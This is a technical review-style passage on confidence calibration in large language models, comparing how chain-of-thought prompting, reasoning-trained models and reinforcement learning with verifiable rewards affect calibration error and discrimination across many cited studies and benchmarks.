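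*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures discrimination, which Fu and colleagues did not. It tests how well the probabilities of the answer options separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without and with a prompt to reason.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
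| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5 → 97.7 | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 0.797 → 0.747 |
| MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 0.800 → 0.761 |

The entropy of the option probabilities also fell by roughly half to three quarters, so the model became more certain while its confidence became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The accuracies are surprisingly high for a model of this size, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than the levels. Some of the fall in AUROC may occur because reasoning mostly fixes mistakes the model was already unsure about, which leaves errors that are harder to detect regardless of how the trace affects confidence.

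The evidence is weaker for answers in free text. Cheng and colleagues made 768 comparisons across eight ways of detecting wrong answers, three reasoning prompts, and four models, one of them reasoning-trained. AUROC fell in 440 comparisons (57%). For perplexity, which is based on token probabilities, the result depended heavily on how they marked the answers. AUROC fell in 41 of 48 comparisons when they matched answers to the text of the reference answer, but in only 23 of 48 when they matched them to its meaning.

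In an earlier study, the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of the examples in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave Meta's LLaMA-30B questions preceded by worked examples with explanations. With four examples instead of none, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 35.6% to 64.4%, but the ECE of its answer-token probability also rose, from 0.048 to 0.283. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in ECE to the long explanation before the answer. But the examples also taught the model the task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same change lowered the ECE from 0.204 to 0.161. LLaMA-30B is also a base model, so the result may not carry over to instruction-tuned ones.

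If the direct answer's probability is more informative, it can help decide whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly and reason only if their confidence was low. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the models reasoned 25–30% less often. All were hybrid models, whose trained reasoning can be switched on or off. The best confidence signal varied by model. Token-based signals worked for gpt-oss-20b, where P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than choosing questions at random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) worked best.

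### Stated confidence

Xiong and colleagues tested two prompts on GPT-3.5. Both asked for an answer and a confidence, and one also told the model to analyse the question step by step. The last column of the table estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if the model was overconfident in every bin.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
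| GSM8K | 28.0 → 80.3 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Date understanding | 47.0 → 73.2 | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8 → 67.9 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Professional law | 45.5 → 51.7 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Business ethics | 67.0 → 61.0 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.90 → 0.91 |

The implied confidence is about 0.9 everywhere, with or without reasoning, so nearly all the change in ECE comes from accuracy. On business ethics, where reasoning made the answers less accurate, the ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell. On GSM8K, the ECE fell by 0.56, but the AUROC also fell, by 0.10, much as in the invented example.

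GPT-4 was a more extreme case. Without reasoning, its stated confidence on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.310 and an AUROC of 0.81. With reasoning, it answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE improved to 0.064 but its AUROC fell to 0.5.

Later models have shown the same ceiling in stated confidence even without a prompt to reason. In Pawitan and Holmes (2025), *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave a confidence of 100 to every answer on a test of formal fallacies, although they got roughly a third of the questions wrong. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models stated a confidence below the maximum in only about 3–13% of responses, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. When stated confidence is this uniform, the ECE depends mostly on accuracy.

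Pawitan and Holmes also measured confidence by whether a model kept its answer when asked to think again. A structured reasoning prompt made GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 much less likely to change their answers, but made little difference to GPT-4o. A model can also keep a wrong answer, so greater persistence doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

Reasoning can raise stated confidence when it starts low. Cheng and colleagues asked a model for Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to break the question into parts, the model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and its certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0, but its answer was wrong. They say reasoning harms self-assessments like this most, though their counts are less clear. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for predicting truthfulness from stated certainty fell in four of the six comparisons that used instruction-tuned models.

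Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a cause in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They found one direction that separated high from low stated confidence and another that separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For these two, it reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

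Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and recommend asking for confidence in a separate run. But the two extremes come from different layers of the network, and the experiment used a base model. It also compared solving a problem with not solving it, so it doesn't show whether a long trace does more harm than a direct answer.

### Which phrases go with high confidence

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, examined whether the wording of a reasoning trace affects the model's confidence in its answer. They added "So, the answer is" to each trace and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then used Lasso regression to predict that probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in the trace. Lasso sets the weights of most phrases to zero and keeps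 only the most predictive ones. The data covered nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions.

In a reasoning-trained Qwen model, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "subtract" were associated with lower confidence. But in a reasoning-trained Llama model, a phrase containing "double check" was associated with higher confidence. Some phrases may only reflect the type of question. For example, "subtract" mostly appears in mathematics.

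To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in a separate run told it to use them. These are the results for the three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Instruction | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | None | 38.2 | 0.121 | 0.733 |
| | Avoid phrases | 28.2 | 0.146 | 0.599 |
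| | Use phrases | 24.0 | 0.148 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 27.4 | 0.329 | 0.587 |
| | Avoid phrases | 50.1 | 0.205 | 0.777 |
| | Use phrases | 29.7 | 0.245 | 0.600 |
| Phi-4 mini | None | 66.0 | 0.285 | 0.509 |
| | Avoid phrases | 65.4 | 0.128 | 0.711 |
| | Use phrases | 24.5 | 0.132 | 0.510 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy. The Phi-4 mini results support this, but Llama 3.3 became less accurate and slightly worse calibrated. Telling the models to use the phrases lowered the ECE of both Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 mini, when it should have made them more overconfident. The same instruction also reduced Phi-4 mini's accuracy to about the level of guessing. The instructions evidently changed more than the phrases, so the experiment doesn't establish that particular words cause overconfidence.

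### Where the signals disagree

Xiong and colleagues also measured the calibration of two signals, stated confidence and answer-token probability, on OpenAI's GPT-3. On GSM8K, accuracy was 11.5% under a prompt that asked for several guesses and 52.3% under a prompt to reason. With reasoning, the ECE of stated confidence was lower (0.475 against 0.774), but that of answer-token probability was higher (0.449 against 0.356). On the other four datasets, both ECEs were lower with reasoning on the two where accuracy was higher, and higher on the two where it wasn't. The prompts differed in more than reasoning, but the pattern suggests that accuracy often matters more to calibration than the choice of signal.

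The table summarises the effect of adding reasoning in each study, with "better" meaning a lower ECE or a better ranking.

| Signal | Study and models | Task | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Fu and colleagues, seven models | MMLU | Higher | Worse in 5 of 7 | Not measured |
| | Cheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Three multiple-choice sets | Higher | Not given | Worse on all 3 |
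| | Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-30B (base) | Four reasoning sets | Higher | Worse on 3 of 4 | Not measured |
| | Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3 | Five sets | Higher on 3 of 5 | Worse on 3 of 5 | Worse on 4 of 5 |
| | Welch and colleagues, four models | Questions about images | Mixed | Worse in 13 of 16 | Worse in 16 of 16 |
| Stated confidence | Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3 | Five sets | Higher on 3 of 5 | Better on 3 of 5 | Close to guessing |
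| | Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Five sets | Higher on 4 of 5 | Better on 4 of 5 | Worse on 3 of 5 |
| Agreement | Welch and colleagues, four models | Questions about images | Mixed | Better in 16 of 16 | Better in 12 of 16 |

The choice of signal clearly explains the opposite results within Welch and colleagues' study, where the models and questions were the same. It explains only part of the difference between Fu and colleagues' results on MMLU and Xiong and colleagues' on GPT-3.5. Token probability had room to rise and stated confidence had little, but reasoning also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 52 percentage points, which would lower the ECE of almost any overconfident signal. Comparing the signals fairly is difficult even within one model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning traces complicated a planned comparison of stated confidence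 with token probability, because the traces named an answer and so biased its probability.

Results also differ for the same signal. With reasoning, token probability became better calibrated overall in GPT-4o but worse in Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions. Agreement ranked answers better with reasoning in most of Welch and colleagues' tests, but Althoubi found it slightly better with reasoning switched off. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement could be underconfident after reasoning on easy mathematics. These differences must come from the models, the questions or how the studies measured calibration.

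## Whether reasoning-trained models know when they are right

In most direct comparisons, reasoning-trained models state better-calibrated confidence than instruction-tuned models from the same family. On hard questions, though, they state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Some studies seem to disagree because one compares a reasoning-trained model with another model, while another compares it with perfect calibration.

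### Comparisons with instruction-tuned models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning-trained models of about 32 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned counterparts. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and on mathematical and non-mathematical subsets of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They gave every model the same prompt, with instructions to solve the question, reason about its confidence and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning-trained model scored better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

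Higher accuracy could explain the lower ECEs, except on factual recall, where reasoning improves accuracy little. The table gives figures for NonambigQA, with average confidence again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Instruction-tuned → reasoning-trained | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
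| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 0.517 → 0.470 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

All four reasoning-trained models were less accurate than their counterparts but had a lower ECE, because their stated confidence fell by more than their accuracy did. Their confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better. Brier scores improved on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, but reasoning probably raised accuracy on those benchmarks, so these gains are weaker evidence that the models know better when they are right.

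In the three exceptions, the instruction-tuned model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An instruction-tuned model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the closest one. They call this advantage unearned. That seems harsh, since failing to find one's answer among the options is good evidence of a mistake, although open questions don't provide this cue.

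*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found a larger difference on a task with known probabilities. Its LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and current age, and asks it to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers checked these probabilities against US life tables. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Most of the models are not matched pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, had ECEs of 0.031 and 0.124. A model can partly calculate these probabilities from what it knows about mortality, so LifeEval may measure skill at estimating odds more than the ability to spot one's own errors.

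*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, and suggests that such questions need too little reasoning for a difference to appear. But Yoon and colleagues found consistent gains for reasoning models on the same kind of question, including on TriviaQA, which both studies used. The results may differ because *Calibration Is Not Enough* averages over each group of models, while Yoon and colleagues compare each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart.

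### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks its work and backtracks. They stopped each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning-trained models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no trace.

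They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. GPT-4.1 did the more complicated edits, such as removing hedges like "I think" and "maybe", or cutting everything that didn't directly support the final answer.

| Trace | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
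| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all the edited traces, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised the ECE about as much as removing the whole trace. Removing the model's explicit discussion of its confidence had little effect. When hedges were removed, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65% on TriviaQA. These confidence levels were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

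Removing alternatives from the trace also removes the evidence of doubt, and a reader who saw only the steps in favour of an answer would be more confident in it too. The experiment therefore shows that the model's stated confidence depends on what the trace contains, but not that searching gives the model special insight into itself.

Instruction-tuned models can get some of the same benefit from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues prompted three such models with examples of slow thinking from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose only from 0.596 to 0.622. The ECEs of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 fell by about 0.04 and 0.05, although both models became slightly less accurate.

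Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, propose an explanation for why the trace matters. A model might have an internal estimate of its confidence that it can report, or it might first have to write out several possible answers and judge its uncertainty from those, much as a user does by sampling repeatedly. To find out which, they tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions and controlled the length of its trace by cutting it off at a token limit, or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it finished early.

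Without a reasoning trace, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, AUROC kept improving with longer traces even though accuracy did not. The model's average confidence in its right answers stayed near 95%, while its confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

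A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Those numbers imply an average confidence of about 89% at 63% accuracy, so the model was still overconfident by roughly 26 percentage points. Podolak and Verma describe the improvement as better calibration, but they measured only AUROC, a ranking metric.

They also showed the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict which answer R1-Distill would give. They treated a prediction spread more evenly over several answers as a sign of greater uncertainty in R1-Distill. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this outside estimate predicted R1-Distill's errors almost as well as R1-Distill's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). The correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often disagreed on individual questions.

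Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can draw on directly. The results also fit a weaker view, that a model contains useful information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Yang and colleagues' probe found such information in a model's activations on the question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap after reasoning. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal state just before the answer was calibrated on factual questions, while Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of datasets and 0.542 on another. That information may have come from the reasoning trace, so this second result doesn't contradict Podolak and Verma.

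Sampling several answers was also a more efficient way to survey possible answers than generating a single trace. Ten short answers without reasoning took about as many tokens as one 200-token trace, and the spread of those answers had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for confidence stated after the trace. However, answers were much more accurate with the trace (55%) than without it (37%). On factual questions alone, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.89 for the spread of answers and 0.84 for stated confidence.

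Stated confidence may also reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let models either submit an answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, in reasoning models as well as others. For reasoning models, it still separated right answers from wrong ones better than a signal from the answer's token probabilities in four of seven tests.

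### Overconfidence on hard questions

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, were less optimistic than Yoon and colleagues and called reasoning models "typically overconfident". They tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini), using only the confidence the models stated. This was often above 85% even when the models were wrong. Calibration was good on the older benchmarks ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where accuracy was high, and poor on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA.

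The study did not compare its models with instruction-tuned ones, so its results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues. R1-Distill-Qwen illustrates both findings. On NonambigQA, it was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct, but its confidence still averaged about 0.69 when its accuracy was 0.49.

Mei and colleagues also correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five benchmarks, and found −1 for Gemini, −0.69 for Claude, and values in between for the other two. A model that stated 90% for everything would have a correlation close to −1, because only its accuracy would change from one benchmark to the next. Claude's confidence apparently adjusted more to difficulty, although each correlation comes from only five points. In the version published in March 2026, Mei and colleagues describe their benchmarks as focused on knowledge-intensive tasks. A longer trace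 often can't supply a missing fact on such tasks.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Podolak and Verma's largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning, starting from no trace. The effect of making a model that already reasons continue for longer is less clear. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of finished traces, calibration did not reliably improve.

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over all the benchmarks, more effort made the models more accurate and better calibrated. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must also have risen by about five points, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose more. On SimpleQA, where accuracy barely improved, the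 ECE rose.

They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is the best support for their claim that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but the comparison excludes every question that the extra reasoning solved, so a model can grow more confident in its remaining mistakes while its overall calibration improves.

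A much-quoted result about Gemini 2.5 Flash concerns how well it predicts experts' confidence in a claim, rather than its confidence in its own answers. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which label many claims as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to predict them. Gemini's average prediction was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about cancer hazards, the bias rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

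Gemini predicted how sure the experts were, and never stated how sure it was of its own answer. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning made the model overrate the scientific evidence, which is a different error from overrating its own answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help it choose the right label either. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

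In the same study, however, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated the labels by less than the instruction-tuned GPT-4o did, with an average of 0.066 compared with 0.283 on a scale where low is 0 and very high is 3. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, quite possibly because the search could find the original reports containing the labels.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, study models' stated confidence in their own answers and argue that reasoning beyond a certain length makes models overconfident. Their evidence is too weak to support this. They tested two instruction-tuned Llama models, neither reasoning-trained, on 47 trick questions. They varied reasoning length by changing the prompt, from asking for a direct answer to asking the model to explore several approaches, and tested the larger model only without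 reasoning. Only 42% of the 1,368 responses were usable, and a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure.

The reported numbers also conflict with each other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. But the study also reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.493 without reasoning and by 0.245 with heavy reasoning. Errors in different bins can cancel out in the overall gap but not in the ECE, so on the same responses

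$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\bigl|\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.044 and a gap of 0.493 therefore cannot both be correct. If the gaps are correct, they contradict the paper's title, since overconfidence was greatest without reasoning and smallest with the most reasoning. Accuracy rose from 0.461 to 0.739 between those two conditions, while average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98.

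*Reasoning Shift* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that shorter traces are safer. It studied changes to the surrounding context that made models reason less, and the models gave the maximum confidence score to more problems under every change than in the ordinary setting. The study didn't check whether those scores were justified.

### Asking for a critique of the trace

A user can also put the extra computation into a second pass, in which the model reviews its first attempt. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the same model the original trace and answer and asked for a new confidence in that answer, without letting the model change it. They tried three prompts. The first neutrally asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, the second told it to look for flaws, and the third did the same as the second but hid the confidence stated on the first pass.

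In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from biographical details and stated 75% confidence. The correct answer is 1969. On the second pass, the model lowered its confidence to 20%, noting that the reasoning trace relied on inexact guesses.

Averaged over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised the ECE slightly, while both prompts that asked for flaws lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved most on SimpleQA, the hardest of the three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of its answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled, and it gave fewer answers at almost every confidence level below 0.8. Mei and colleagues suggest that something in Claude's undisclosed implementation may be responsible, but have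 no evidence for a particular cause.

The gains for the other two models are also hard to interpret, because the study reports calibration error but doesn't measure whether correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A prompt that asks for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model without making its mistakes easier to identify. The StrategyQA results are consistent with this, since the models found those questions easier and the third prompt slightly raised their average ECE.

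### Current models on Humanity's Last Exam

The most recent calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which carries an update from September 17, 2026, asks each model for an answer and a stated confidence. It reports the root-mean-square calibration error,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2},$$

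which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE with the same bins. Among the ten most accurate entries, the nine with a published error ranged from 20 to 57 percentage points.

The table shows the top three, followed by four named models whose scores the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists as of February 18, 2026. The last column gives the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

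| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, September 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second place, September 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Third place, September 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

The second- and third-place entries were almost equally accurate, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other had an error of 51, close to what a model would get by always reporting full confidence. Good calibration is therefore possible at this level of difficulty, but accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

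Calibration errors on this benchmark have fallen since early 2025, when Scale AI reported 83 for OpenAI's o1, which had 8.0% accuracy, and 34 for o3, which had 20.3%. These figures are slightly imprecise. For o1 and o3-mini, the published error is about two points below the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which shouldn't be possible if both were calculated from the same responses.

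Higher accuracy accounts for much of the fall in calibration error. In August 2025, the most accurate entry in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50, and adding the two suggests an average stated confidence of roughly 75%. The same calculation gives about 94% for the leading entry in September 2026. The newer leader's error was 11 points lower even though it apparently stated higher confidence.

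The benchmark probably makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a calibration error of 46 here but was well calibrated on ConfidenceBench. The benchmark's creators accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it, which favours questions that invite confident mistakes. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

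## How reinforcement learning damages calibration and how rewards can restore it

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a mistake, so guessing never lowers the reward. If the model also states its confidence, the reward is the same whether it writes 30% or 100%.

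### How a correctness reward concentrates probability

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR pushes a model towards a single response. On any one question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct responses, and a model can maximise it by giving one of them a probability of 1. But the reward doesn't require this concentration, because spreading the probability over several correct responses earns just as much, as they acknowledge in their proof.

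The way training proceeds does favour concentration. Imagine a simplified model that picks a whole response at once, giving response $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ through a softmax. If $J$ is the expected reward, each correct response's logit rises in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(1-J).$$

Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong responses share the other 0.4. Although both responses are correct, the first one's logit rises twice as fast as the second's (0.16 against 0.08), so a small initial preference for one correct response over another grows.

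A model that always writes the same correct response to a question is right to be certain of it, but the model is overconfident if it is just as certain of a wrong answer to a similar question. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, while a small change to a question can change the correct answer.

### What happens to confidence during training

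Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-reasoning mode, on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They don't name the confidence signal where they report this rise, but the error figures given with it match their results for sequence probability. They define sequence probability as the product of all the token probabilities, which would be close to 0 for a long response, so they presumably adjusted it for length. The rise shows that the model's text became more predictable, not that the model stated a higher probability of being right.

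The effect on calibration is less clear. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ECE of sequence probability fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues emphasise a measure of overconfidence that rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define it as the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins, but both values are larger than the corresponding total ECE, so they must have calculated it differently.

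Stated confidence shows a more consistent pattern. Three papers report stated confidence before and after RLVR: *Beyond Binary Rewards*, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). All three tested models on tasks similar to the training set and on new kinds of task.

| Study | Model and training set | Similar tasks, accuracy (%) | Similar tasks, ECE | New tasks, accuracy (%) | New tasks, ECE |
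|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1 → 72.9 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8 → 52.5 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59.3 → 64.2 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4 → 43.9 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6 → 66.6 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4 → 47.2 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
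| | Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2 → 59.5 | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0 → 40.5 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

The ECE fell as accuracy rose on similar tasks, but on new tasks the ECE rose in every row, while accuracy improved less or fell. But for two other models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the ECE on new tasks barely changed.

High accuracy on a benchmark can also hide overconfidence. After training on HotpotQA, the RLVR model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its accuracy there was about 90%.

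### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in work done at Amazon) compares GRPO with supervised training on reference answers. It measures confidence as the probability of the answer token. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained separately on 500 commonsense questions and on 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. XSTest is a set of safety prompts the model had not trained on.

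| Training | CommonsenseQA, accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA, ECE | XSTest, accuracy (%) | XSTest, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 0.168 | 83.6 | 0.155 |
| Supervised | 81.3 | 0.060 | 86.8 | 0.068 |
| GRPO | 83.8 | 0.148 | 86.2 | 0.135 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 82.4 | 0.106 | 88.7 | 0.064 |

The model was overconfident before training and remained so after GRPO. Supervised training greatly improved calibration, but the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. This could explain much of the difference in calibration, since a model usually gives an answer a probability close to 1 once its reasoning has reached that answer.

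Yaldiz and colleagues confirmed that effect by replacing the model's trace with one that supported a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They also sampled 64 responses per question before training, and the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94.6% of the responses. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model produces, so it had almost no responses expressing doubt to favour.

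Their remedy, in the last row of the table, trains the answer token separately with an extra loss, while GRPO still trains the rest of the response. The extra loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 if the response is correct, and pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability if it is wrong.

### How GRPO's normalisation causes overconfidence

The algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours calibration. GRPO scores response $i$, with reward $r_i$, by comparing it with the other responses in its group:

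$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

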